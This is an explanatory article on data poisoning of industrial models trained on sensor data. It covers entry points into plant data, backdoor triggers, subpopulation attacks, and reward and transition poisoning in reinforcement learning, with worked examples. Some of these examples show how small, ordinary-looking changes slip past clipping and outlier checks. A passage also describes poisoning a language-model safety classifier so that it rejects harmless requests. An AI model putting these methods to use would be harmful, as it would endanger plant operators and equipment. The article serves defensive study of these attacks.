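# Data poisoning in reinforcement and transfer learning for industrial models trained on sensor data

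## What is data poisoning, and where does it enter sensor-trained models?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds, changes or removes records so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. The first examples came from computer security. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists attacks on software that generated worm signatures (2006) and on spam filters (2008). Researchers state the size of an attack as its poisoning rate, which is the share of training records that the attacker has changed or, for systems that learn by trial and error, the share of training episodes.

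Industrial models learn largely from sensors on equipment such as pumps, turbines, reactors and substations, which measure temperature, pressure, flow, vibration or voltage. Plants keep these readings for years, and engineers use them to build models that forecast demand, spot failing machines, detect tampering with the process, or choose control settings. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the volume of data as one reason poisoned records go undetected, because nobody can inspect every sample.

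### Poisoning, evasion and false data injection

Two other kinds of attack resemble data poisoning. In evasion, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model but not its training data. In false data injection, the attacker falsifies readings to mislead a controller or an operator directly, which works even if the plant doesn't use machine learning. For example, a controller that fills a tank until the level sensor reads 80% will overfill it if someone holds the reading at 60%.

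Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on power-grid models, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here *x* is the model's input, *y* its output, *θ* the model's parameters and *L* the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The attacker looks for the change *δ* that makes the loss as large as possible while staying small enough to pass the checks for bad data. Agah and colleagues use this expression for both evasion and poisoning and distinguish them by timing. Evasion adds *δ* while the model is in use, and poisoning adds it to the training data.

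For poisoning the expression is a shorthand. Training produces *θ* from the data, so a change to the data changes *θ* too, and the attacker faces one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{D'} \; L(\theta(D'),\, x,\, y) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(D') = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta, D')$$

*D'* is the poisoned training set, and *x* and *y* now stand for clean data that the model meets later. Zhao and colleagues call this bilevel optimisation. It takes a lot of computing, and many attackers would use a cruder heuristic instead. The nesting also explains a practical difference between the attacks. Evasion lasts only as long as the attacker keeps altering inputs, whereas a poisoned model keeps making errors on clean readings until its owner repairs or replaces it.

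A single false reading can be used for both evasion and poisoning. Many electricity forecasters draw temperatures from an outside weather service. According to Agah and colleagues, Chen and colleagues showed in 2019 that an evasion attack that changes a temperature by only a degree can push the demand forecast far too high or too low. An overestimate leads the operator to start generators that nobody needs, while an underestimate may force it to cut customers off. In the same year, Liang and colleagues poisoned a forecaster's training data with false temperatures and false loads and found it vulnerable to both, even with detectors in place. If a utility receives a false temperature on Tuesday, stores it with Tuesday's true load, and retrains the forecaster on those records a month later, the reading that distorted Tuesday's forecast also poisons the training data.

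Whether such a record counts as poison depends on intent. A saboteur who only wanted to trip a compressor may leave a day of false readings in the archive without considering any model. Those readings can harm a later model as much as deliberate poisoning would, and nobody can determine the motive from the readings.

Researchers have studied evasion far more than poisoning. Agah and colleagues attribute this to an assumption that training is secure. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports the same imbalance for models that detect attacks on industrial plants, so claims about poisoning industrial models have fewer experiments behind them than claims about evasion.

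### What an attacker may want

Take, as an illustration, a model that reads vibration signals from forty pumps and flags bearings close to failure.

An attacker may want to make the model useless, which NIST calls an availability attack. Enough wrong records scattered through the training set would make the pump model raise alarms at random until the operators switched it off. The owner has a fair chance of noticing because the model also does badly in testing, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the owner has already paid for the training by then.

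A targeted error is harder to detect than a general loss of accuracy. An attacker might want the model to miss failures in pump 17 but work properly everywhere else. If pump 17 supplies a fortieth of the test data, mostly from normal operation, missing its failures barely changes the average accuracy. Zhao and colleagues describe a related attack by Jagielski and colleagues that lowers a model's performance on one subpopulation of the data while preserving its accuracy on the rest.

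A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. For the pump model, the trigger might be a brief ripple in the vibration signal that makes the model report a healthy bearing regardless of its actual condition. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. In a plant, the attacker would have to tamper with data twice, perhaps months apart. The second step would presumably be unnecessary if the process itself produced the trigger, such as a rare combination of load and temperature. Controllers and robots can also have backdoors, but the trigger then causes a harmful action rather than a wrong label.

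Attacks also differ in what they alter. Zhao and colleagues distinguish attacks that change only the labels (the answers attached to training examples), attacks that change only the inputs and leave the labels correct, and attacks that change both or invent whole records. Input-only attacks are called "clean-label" attacks, and they are difficult to defend against because an engineer who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

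Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the settings, and black-box when the attacker knows almost nothing. Grey-box attacks lie between, and one common grey-box assumption is that the attacker has data distributed like the training data, which a stolen copy of a plant's archive would provide.

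### Reinforcement learning and transfer learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that maximise reward accumulated over time. At each step *t* the system observes a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

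where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Agah and colleagues describe an example from Pan and colleagues (2021), who worked on systems that run a power grid with renewable generation. The action is to change a generator's set point, the output it should hold, or to change the connections between lines. The aim is to minimise operating cost, so the reward can be the cost with a minus sign, and the state would include measurements of the grid such as loads and line flows.

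In online reinforcement learning, the system learns by trying actions and observing the results. Few plant managers would allow that on running equipment, so the trials usually run in a simulator. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards. A plant's archive already holds sensor readings and control actions, and engineers can calculate the rewards from them. An attacker can therefore poison the training data by falsifying the readings, actions or rewards. Agah and colleagues cite a case where Gunn and colleagues (2022) altered the trajectories from which an energy-pricing system learned. Such attacks can stall learning, lose the operator money or raise peak demand.

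Transfer learning adapts a model from one task, site or simulator to another. Suppose a compressor manufacturer trains a fault detector on thousands of hours of data from its test rigs. This step, called pre-training, gives the model an encoder, which turns raw signals into features for later layers. A customer with few recorded faults then fine-tunes the model by training some or all of its parameters further on the customer's own data. A policy that learns in a simulator and then adjusts to the real plant follows the same pattern.

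In this arrangement, poisoned records can enter through the manufacturer's data, which the customer never sees, or through the customer's own data. Hershkovitz (2026) notes in *Data Poisoning Primer* that language models' fine-tuning sets are easier to influence than their pre-training data because they are smaller and narrower. Size matters for sensor data too, since fifty false records make up 0.005% of a million records but 5% of a thousand.

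### From the sensor to the model

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, controllers, actuators and software that run a physical process. Its main computing parts are programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers beside the machinery, and a supervisory system that collects data from the controllers over a network (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*). One reading passing through such a system might be a compressor's discharge temperature of 71 °C.

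Anyone with physical access to a **sensor** can change its readings without a password, including a technician during calibration, a contractor, or an intruder with a heat source. This affects one instrument at a time. Some sensors are outside the operator's site, though. Weather data comes from an external service, and a household electricity meter is mounted on the wall of the customer who pays the bill. Agah and colleagues cite work in which poisoned meter data misled the detectors that utilities use to catch electricity theft.

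**The controller** converts the sensor's electrical signal into degrees and acts on the result. Someone who can change its program or settings could alter the conversion, making both the control action and the stored record wrong. This requires an engineering workstation or a network path to the controller, and intruders do gain such access. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), reporting on a roundup by the security firm Kaspersky, describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who switched refrigeration valves to manual and kept them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them.

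**The supervisory system.** Here operators see the 71 °C on a screen, and here the plant sets its alarms. Operators, engineers and vendors with remote accounts can all reach it, as can anyone who steals their credentials. In a separate 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, stolen credentials that work on both office and plant systems tied with ransomware as the most frequently cited type of incident, at 31%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). (OT, operational technology, is the trade's name for the computers that run machinery.)

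The **historian** is the database where a plant stores its readings and control actions over time. Anyone with write access or an administrator's login on the database server can alter it. Unlike changes at the sensor or controller, a change here doesn't disturb the process. If the operator saw a compressor reading of 71 °C and an attacker later changes the stored value to 64 °C, nothing on the plant floor would prompt anyone to look.

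Poisoning can enter through the saved training set. Data engineers export historical sensor data, clean it and save it, often on a file share or in cloud storage that a contractor can also open. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* stresses that many plants build or periodically refresh their detectors offline in this way, from historian logs, archived traces and exported datasets. Earlier poisoning studies of such detectors concentrated on models that update themselves continuously. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) warns that even limited access to the training data is enough for an attack. Cleaning the data may not help, and Hershkovitz observes that normalising and deduplicating records can even remove the surface irregularities that would have revealed tampering.

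Some engineers compute a controller directly from recorded data, without first building a model. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) shows mathematically how an attacker can alter only this data, offline, and guarantee that the resulting controller makes the physical system unstable.

Someone with access to a deployed model's file can change its parameters directly. NIST calls this model poisoning and distinguishes it from data poisoning, since the training data may be clean. The other entry points remain open after deployment, because an owner who retrains the model to account for machine wear and recipe changes uses the archive again.

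An attacker who gains access still has to know what to change. Help Net Security argues that sending a write command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but that process engineering knowledge, such as which valve positions will wreck a compressor, is scarce. Poisoning is probably similar, in that degrading a model takes little more than write access, while causing a specific error requires some idea of which readings matter and when.

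That knowledge is getting easier to obtain. According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026), the security company Dragos saw several state-aligned groups in 2025 identify engineering workstations and copy configuration and alarm files to learn how the controls work. Umer and colleagues generated more than 100,000 attack patterns from the recorded data of a working water treatment plant, which suggests that attackers could learn a lot from archived data alone. The intrusions in these reports had purposes other than poisoning a model, so they are evidence only that attackers reach the places where poisoning could happen.

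### Labels, maintenance records, simulators and vendor models

A fault detector learns from sensor readings and from labels that mark which hours were faulty, and those labels usually come from maintenance records. If a technician closes a work order as "no fault found" when a bearing is failing, a week of its vibration data is labeled as normal. Someone could do this deliberately with a login to the maintenance system, without access to the control system. The false labels are hard to notice during training. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which deep networks fitted completely random labels with zero training error and then failed on new data.

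Anomaly detectors learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. They are often trained without labels, but someone still has to choose which period counts as normal, and that choice serves as a label. If the period contains tampering, the detector learns to treat the tampering as normal.

Simulators have been sabotaged in at least one real case, though the target was not a learning system. Researchers at SentinelLabs uncovered fast16, a tool with core components dating to 2005 that corrupted the results of engineering simulation software. According to Help Net Security, one of its mechanisms acted only in simulations of explosion and compression above 30 g/cm³, a density that uranium or plutonium reaches when compressed in a nuclear weapon. Engineers received distorted results with no sign that anything was wrong. A policy trained in such a simulator would learn the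 distorted physics. The attacker would need access to the computer that runs the simulation, which may be an ordinary office machine far from any plant.

A model from a vendor carries any faults or tampering from earlier in its supply chain. The vendor's staff, anyone who has broken into the vendor's systems, and anyone who handles the file on its way to the buyer could tamper with it. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports results from SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), a survey of industrial organisations. In that survey, 30% of respondents named supply-chain compromise as a way in for attackers, up from 21% a year earlier. Removable media, which include USB drives and the laptops and disks that vendors bring on site, rose from 15% to 24%. These figures cover all kinds of attack, not only tampering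 with models. In another SANS survey, only 20% of organisations had a fully functional programme for managing third-party risk, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

### How many plants are exposed

In the survey on AI threats, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control, according to Help Net Security. Of the deployments already in operation, 26% could send data or commands to the control system, usually through the cloud. For another 26%, respondents were unsure whether their setup could do so.

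Part of the uncertainty comes from divided ownership. One company supplies the AI platform, another hosts it, and a third made the automation equipment it connects to. According to the survey, no single party documents whether the combined system can send commands. The answers are self-reported, and OPSWAT, a security vendor that sells products in this area, helps SANS Institute present the results. The figures show where a bad output could go, but not how many models have been poisoned. Very few respondents cited poor data quality as a limit on using AI for defence.

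In his survey report, Michael Hoffman recommends checks between the AI and the controller: reject values outside equipment limits, cap how fast a value can change, flag anything outside the normal operating range, and have a person approve changes that affect safety. These would stop a poisoned model from driving a machine past its limits in one step. But a set point that is two degrees too high and still well inside the normal range would pass the automatic checks every day.

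## How does poisoning create false correlations and bias?

Most models learn by adjusting their parameters to reduce their average error on the training data. Training does not test whether a feature is physically connected to the outcome. If the pumps on one production line fail more often in the records, the line number helps to predict failure, and the model will use it. An association that holds in the training data but not in the real process is called a spurious correlation, and a model that bases its predictions on one has learned a shortcut.

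Models learn shortcuts even without an attacker. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) cites models in sheet-metal manufacturing that predicted product quality from sensor data but relied on production speed and neglected the forces applied to the metal. Policies can learn shortcuts too. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving assistant trained where traffic jams occur only by day. It may learn to associate jams with bright light and then respond badly to a jam at night.

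### Why simple features win

Each training step changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With small changes to a few parameters, a model can reduce its error by using a yes-or-no flag or a spike that always appears at the same point in a signal. The signature of a worn bearing takes longer to learn because the model has to combine many readings to recognize it. Once the model can predict the labels well from the flag or spike, little error remains to drive further learning.

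*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls this tendency simplicity bias and gives two other reasons why models learn shortcuts. A shortcut can be less noisy than the relevant feature, which makes it the better predictor in the training data. Very large models can also memorise the few examples that contradict the shortcut, so those examples no longer push the model towards the relevant feature. The survey also cites work in which models learned a spurious correlation that was no easier to learn than the relevant one, so simplicity is only part of the explanation.

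Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, tested this on signals. They used two-class datasets from a public archive and added a spike at the first point of every training example in one class, leaving the other class and the test data unchanged. On GunPoint, a set of human movement recordings, a standard neural network's accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, about the same as guessing. At least 24 of the 40 datasets showed a clear effect, and six of those contain sensor readings.

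One of the six comes from the accelerometer of a robot dog walking on cement or carpet. After Ibarra and colleagues added the spike to every carpet example, the network became most sensitive to the start of the signal, where the spike was, and nearly insensitive to the rest. The experiment shows that a network can depend almost entirely on a shortcut. However, an attacker could rarely mark every example of a class, and the experiment doesn't show how little poison would create such a shortcut.

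### A worked example: the maintenance flag

Suppose a plant has 10,000 machine records, of which 500 are faults. Each record has a maintenance flag that shows whether a technician serviced the machine that week. The flag is set in 200 records, and 10 of those are faults. The fault rate is therefore 5% with or without the flag, so the flag is not correlated with faults.

An attacker now adds 50 records that have both the flag and a fault label, for a poisoning rate of about 0.5%. The overall fault rate rises from 5% to about 5.5%, which could pass for ordinary variation, but the rate among flagged records rises from 5% to 24%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the attacker instead adds no records and moves 50 flags from healthy records to faulty ones.

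| | Clean data | 50 flagged faults added | 50 flags moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 10,000 | 10,050 | 10,000 |
| Faults overall | 500 (5%) | 550 (5.5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Flagged records | 200 | 250 | 200 |
| Faults among flagged records | 10 (5%) | 60 (24%) | 60 (30%) |
| Faults among unflagged records | 490 (5%) | 490 (5%) | 440 (4.5%) |

What a classifier does with the added records is easiest to see in odds, the number of faults divided by the number of healthy records. In the poisoned data, the odds of a fault with the flag are exactly six times the odds without it:

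$$\frac{60/190}{490/9310} = 6$$

In the clean data this ratio is 1. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, computes the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of features. If the flag were the only input, its weight would be 0 on the clean data and ln 6, or about 1.8, on the poisoned data. Using the flag lowers the total training loss by about 2% on the poisoned data, compared with no reduction on the clean data, and that is enough for the model to learn to use it.

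If the model raises an alarm only when a fault is more likely than not, the flag can't trigger one by itself, because 24% is below 50%, but it can cause a false alarm when combined with other evidence. For example, if a machine's vibration alone indicates a 20% chance of a fault, or odds of 1 to 4, and the flag contributes independently, the flag raises the odds to 6 to 4, a 60% chance, and the alarm goes off. The same happens to any flagged machine whose other readings indicate a chance above about 14%.

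Many plants would choose a lower threshold, since a missed fault usually costs more than an inspection. At a threshold of 20%, a model with no other evidence would raise an alarm based on the flag alone. In the clean data, it would do so for all 200 flagged machines, and 190 of those alarms would be false. These false alarms would amount to only 1.9% of the records.

An attacker who wants the model to miss faults could relabel the ten flagged faults as healthy. The fault rate among flagged records would drop to zero and the overall rate to 4.9%. Because faults are rare, these ten records are the only examples of faults on recently serviced machines, so relabeling them would leave the model with none to learn from.

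How much a few false records affect a model depends on its type. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares three common classifiers on tabular data when an attacker tries to change the prediction for one chosen row. On six of the datasets, a single poisoned row succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases against a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and in at most 5% against logistic regression. A tree can isolate a small region of the data and let one or two records decide the prediction there, whereas logistic regression fits one set of weights to all the records. The attack on the random forest failed for 16 target rows, each of which had an exact duplicate with the correct label in the training data.

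Logistic regression is not safe for that reason. In the maintenance example, it would learn the false weight because all 50 records push in the same direction.

Moving flags instead of adding records is a small case of associative poisoning. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks that change how often two features occur together but leave each feature's distribution intact. An engineer who counted the flags and faults in the table's last column would still find 200 and 500. The paper concerns generative models and does not test fault classifiers. It argues that defences that examine only the training set will probably fail, because the poisoned data contains no independent standard for how the features should be related. Plant engineers often have such knowledge from outside the data, for example that a pump's flow and motor current should rise together.

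### Backdoors as planted correlations

The maintenance flag is a weak trigger because 190 healthy records also carry it. If the attacker marked the same 50 fault records with a pattern that no clean record contains, all 50 marked records would be faults and no example would contradict the association. The model would then have a backdoor. Liu and colleagues write the relationship as

$$P(Y = y_t \mid Z \neq 0,\ \text{poisoned data}) = 1$$

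Here *Z* is the trigger (*Z* = 0 when it is absent), *Y* is the label and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the label the attacker wants. The trigger has no effect on the label in the real process, so it meets the definition of a spurious feature. Liu and colleagues conclude that methods for dealing with triggers could help with other spurious features, and vice versa, but they found only a few researchers who had tried this.

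The most obvious limit of this comparison is intent. Production speed became a shortcut in the sheet-metal case because of how the factory ran, and an engineer who knows the factory could work out why. An attacker can instead choose a pattern with no history in the plant and design it to be easy to learn.

Accidental shortcuts are also usually widespread in the training data. In a standard example from image recognition, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a classifier learns to identify the birds by the background. A photograph of a duck on grass exposes the mistake. In a factory, data from a second site might expose a similar shortcut. A backdoor comes from a few poisoned records, and clean data from any number of sites won't expose it if none of it contains the trigger.

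An attacker can also choose when a backdoor acts, provided they can produce the trigger in the model's input. An accidental shortcut fails whenever conditions change, whether the moment is harmless or dangerous. If the trigger is a rare state of the process itself, the attacker has less control over the timing, and the backdoor behaves more like an accidental shortcut.

### How few examples are enough

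Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how rare a spurious correlation can be before a network stops learning it. They used three image collections, showing handwritten digits, clothing, and everyday objects and animals, each with 50,000 to 60,000 training examples. They added a fixed pattern to a few images of one class, without changing the labels, and trained five networks for each setting. Then they added the pattern to test images and counted those whose predicted probability of belonging to that class rose by more than ten percentage points.

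For their strongest pattern, random noise across the whole image, the count rose significantly with only one to three marked examples. Small patterns in one corner generally had less effect. A ten-point rise doesn't always change the final answer. When Yang and colleagues measured wrong answers directly, accuracy on marked test images began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training examples. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. For the objects and animals, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the networks, including those trained on hundreds of marked images.

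Natural patterns can also create false correlations. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues removed every photograph with a particular setting, such as autumn, from the training data, then put back a few that showed only one kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs significantly increased the number of times the network mistook other objects in that setting for the chosen one. An industrial equivalent would be an operating state that appears in the archive a dozen times, always with the same label.

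Yang and colleagues' mathematical analysis, based on linear regression, suggests why so few examples can matter. If the pattern is strong compared with the normal variation in that part of the input, its effect jumps as soon as the share of marked examples rises above zero. By the same reasoning, a plant's steadiest sensor channels would be the easiest places to introduce a false correlation, since a small deviation stands out there. Yang and colleagues did not test this on sensor data, and they warn that their findings may not carry over from images.

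Text classifiers can also learn planted correlations from a small share of their training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data for a safety classifier that screens requests to a language model. The poisoned classifier rejected up to 100% of harmless requests written in a chosen format, while the clean classifier rejected almost none.

### Shortcuts that make data useless

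Attackers can also use shortcuts to ruin a model outright. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined four attacks that add changes too small to see to every training image. Such attacks were often designed to stop companies from training face recognition on people's photographs without permission. A simple linear model could identify each image's class from the added changes alone with 91.5% to 100% accuracy, compared with only 49.9% from the clean images.

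The changes were almost linearly separable, meaning that straight boundaries could divide one class from another. A deep network trained on images with these changes learns them because they are much easier to learn than the images' own features. It learns little else, so it does poorly on test images without the changes. To check that separability was enough, Yu and colleagues generated simple separable noise unrelated to the images. Training on images with this noise reduced a network's accuracy on a clean ten-class test from 94.69% to 13.54%. Generating the noise took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for earlier attacks on the same images. The result doesn't prove that every attack of this kind needs separable changes.

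These figures apply when the attacker has changed every training image. When Yu and colleagues poisoned 80% of the images, the network scored 86.3%, compared with 86.5% when they trained it on the clean 20% alone. The poisoned images were useless for training but did not stop the network from learning from the clean ones. If sensor data behaves as these images do, an attacker who poisoned part of a plant's archive might likewise do little more than reduce the amount of usable data.

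When the poisoning targeted only one class instead, accuracy for that class dropped to 2.7%, while accuracy for the other nine stayed at 94.7%. If a plant's only examples of cavitation (vapour bubbles that damage a pump) come from one test rig, an attacker who can alter that rig's data might stop the model from recognising cavitation without affecting its other predictions.

### Bias against one group of machines

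Bias is systematic error in one direction or for one group of machines, sites or operating conditions. The poisoned maintenance model is biased because it overstates the risk of every recently serviced machine. An attacker can produce this kind of error on purpose through subpopulation poisoning. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines two measures of the harm. Target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the chosen group, and collateral damage is the rise everywhere else. The attacker wants large target damage with collateral damage close to zero.

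The attacker adds records that resemble the group but have the wrong label, and the model later misclassifies unaltered records from that group, so the attack needs no trigger. *Fragile Giants* (2024) notes that the attack targets a whole distribution rather than a list of known examples, so in a plant the damage would extend to readings that the chosen machine hasn't produced yet. Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only add records, doesn't know the model's parameters, and has a separate dataset similar to the training data.

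The researchers selected groups either by labels already in the data, which for machines might be a site or model number, or by clustering similar records. These clusters might correspond to operating conditions such as cold starts at low load. They were nearly always easier to attack than the labeled groups, because a model can learn a separate answer for records it already represents similarly.

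Jagielski and colleagues raised a face classifier's error for one group by 50 percentage points by adding 29 photographs to a training set of 7,000. On a table of census records, 48 added rows raised the error for one group by 67 points. Film reviews were harder to poison. In the worst-hit group of reviews, the error rose by 5 points when the attacker added half as many records as the group contained, and by 51 points when the attacker added twice as many. Average collateral damage outside the targeted group was mostly below 1.5 points, and 2.9 in the worst setting. None of the data came from sensors, and the census table was the closest in type to machine records.

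Average accuracy hides this kind of damage, as with the missed failures in pump 17. If accuracy falls by 50 percentage points for one of forty equally represented pumps, accuracy across the fleet falls by only 1.25 points.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on defence. Suppose that *n* training records come from *k* distinct groups, and that the model decides about each group using only that group's records. Then some attack that adds at most *n/k* records is more likely than not to change what the model learns. For 10,000 records from forty pumps, that is at most 250 added records. Intuitively, enough false records can outweigh a group's true ones, and no algorithm can tell from the records alone which are false. Real models share information between groups, so the theorem describes them only roughly. It also doesn't cover defences in which a person checks the data.

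Some groups are much harder to attack than others. Even when false records outnumbered true ones by two to one, no group in these experiments fell to zero accuracy. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) used stronger attacks on the same census data and found that susceptibility varied widely between groups. Neither an attacker nor an owner can therefore assume they know how vulnerable a particular machine is.

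### Poisoning and unrepresentative sampling

Models often perform badly on some groups because the training data contains too few examples of them. Liu and colleagues call this group selection bias. The proportions of the groups differ between training and use, but the relationship between readings and outcomes stays the same. A model trained mostly on new compressors will do badly on old ones, even if every record of an old compressor is accurate. Bias can also come from a pre-trained model whose training data was unbalanced.

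Poisoning with false labels changes the relationships in the data, so correcting for unbalanced group sizes can make the resulting bias worse. A common correction gives each record a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. Suppose plant A has 9,900 records and plant B has 100, both with a fault rate of 5%. The correction makes plant B count as much as plant A. If an attacker adds 20 false fault records to plant B, its apparent fault rate rises to 25 in 120, or 21%. After weighting, each false record counts about 80 times as much as a record from plant A, which increases the effect of plant B's false fault rate on the model.

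The same 20 records would move plant A's fault rate only from 5% to 5.2%. Poisoning therefore worsens an existing imbalance when it affects a group with few records, because each false record has more influence there. Deleting records can also worsen the imbalance. If someone removed plant B's five true faults, the model would have no example of a failure at that plant.

Poisoning creates a new bias when the clean model treated the targeted group well. In the maintenance example, flagged and unflagged machines had identical fault rates until the attacker added his records. Jagielski and colleagues report a case from the census data in which the clean model predicted income correctly for 91.4% of Black women who were high-school graduates, compared with 83.7% of people overall. The attack reduced accuracy for the group to 76.7%. An audit limited to groups the clean model served badly would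 not have covered these women.

Collecting more true records from the affected group helps in both cases, but the poison stays in the data until someone removes it. If plant B gathered 900 more records with the usual 5% fault rate, the 20 false records would still raise its apparent fault rate to 6.9%.

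## How do false rewards and records mislead reinforcement learning?

A policy can learn a false correlation between an action and its reward. It then takes the wrong action for as long as it runs, whereas a fault detector that has learned a false correlation gives wrong answers about machines. The attacker doesn't need a trigger, because the policy errs in ordinary operation.

Most reinforcement learning methods compare actions by their long-run value, *Q*. This is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, plus the rewards that follow if the system acts as well as possible from then on. The values satisfy the Bellman equation:

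$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} V(s')\, P(s' \mid s,a) \quad\text{where}\quad V(s') = \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

*R* is the immediate reward, *P* is the probability that the action leads to state *s'*, and *V* is the value of the best action *b* available in that state. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The best policy picks the action with the highest *Q* in each state.

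A system that learns from a plant's archive must estimate *R* and *P* from the records. A simple learner estimates *R* as the average recorded reward for each action in each state, and *P* as the share of records in which each next state followed. False records distort these estimates and every value calculated from them with the Bellman equation.

### A pump with two speeds

In a simple example, a pump is always in the same state and can run at normal or fast speed. After the cost of power and wear, normal speed earns 1.00 per step and fast speed earns 0.80. With a discount factor of 0.99, running at normal speed forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and running at fast speed forever is worth 80. The archive holds 1,000 records for each speed, and for simplicity, all records for a given speed show the same reward.

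An attacker changes 2.5% of the records by raising 50 of the fast-speed rewards from 0.80 to 5.00. The mean reward for fast speed rises by 50 × 4.2 / 1,000 = 0.21, to 1.01, which is now higher than the mean for normal speed. The learner switches to fast speed, which has an estimated return of 101, but the pump's true return falls from 100 to 80.

Clipping every reward to the range 0 to 1 before training prevents the flip. The 50 false rewards drop to 1.00, which brings the mean for fast speed to 0.81, so the learner keeps to normal speed. The attacker could still set normal-speed rewards to 0, which is within the range, but would need 201 false records to bring the normal-speed mean below 0.80.

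### The smallest change that works

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, treated this kind of attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker has a target policy π† and looks for the smallest change to the recorded rewards that makes it the best policy by a set margin *ε*:

$$\min_{r}\; \lVert r - r^0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } s \text{ and every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

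Here *r*<sup>0</sup> holds the true rewards and *r* holds the false ones, from which the learner computes *Q*. For the simple learner described above, finding the best attack is a convex problem, so standard software solves it exactly.

Which change is smallest depends on how the attacker measures size. The table compares three attacks on the pump that all give fast speed a margin of 0.01.

| Attack | Records changed | Largest change | Total change | Result after clipping to 0–1 |
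|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise 50 fast-speed rewards | 50 | 4.2 | 210 | Normal speed wins |
| Raise all fast-speed rewards | 1,000 | 0.21 | 210 | Tie |
| Raise all fast-speed rewards and lower all normal-speed rewards | 2,000 | 0.105 | 210 | Fast speed wins |

An attacker with brief access to the archive would prefer the first attack, and one worried about outlier checks would prefer the last. Clipping doesn't stop the last attack because its false rewards of 0.905 and 0.895 look ordinary.

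Ma and colleagues proved that an attacker can produce any target policy by changing the rewards, if the false rewards can be any size. For fixed transition probabilities, the Bellman equation pairs each set of rewards with exactly one set of action values. The attacker can therefore choose action values that favour the target policy and calculate the rewards that produce them.

They also bounded the size of the attack. Let *D* be the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative, plus the margin. The largest single change in the smallest successful attack then lies between ½(1 − *γ*)*D* and ½(1 + *γ*)*D*. For the pump, *D* is 0.21, so the range is about 0.001 to 0.209, and the actual figure, 0.105, is in the middle. Because the discount is so close to 1, the range is too wide to be of much use to an owner.

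In one experiment, the learner controlled a simulated vehicle with a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimises a quadratic cost. It learned from 400 recorded steps of random driving. On clean data it drove the vehicle to the point (0, 0), and on poisoned data to (0, 1), as the attacker intended. The change to the rewards, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, was 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. The attack also redirected the learner in two grid mazes, where the changes to the rewards were 2.64 and 0.38, compared with 21.61 and 11.09 for the original rewards.

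The attacker in these experiments had the full dataset and knew exactly how the learner estimates rewards and transitions. The vehicle's controller still limited the attack, because a linear quadratic regulator can only learn control rules that are optimal for some quadratic cost.

### False transitions, actions and states

An attacker can also mislead the learner by falsifying which state follows an action. Suppose the pump's archive includes a repair state, in which the pump earns nothing for ten steps before it returns to service. Neither speed in fact leads to repair, but an attacker edits 27 of the 1,000 normal-speed records so that a repair appears to follow. The learner then estimates a 2.7% chance of repair after each step at normal speed. This lowers the estimated value of always running at normal speed from 100 to about 79.6, just below the 80 for fast speed, so the learner switches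 to fast. Clipping the rewards doesn't prevent this, because they are all genuine.

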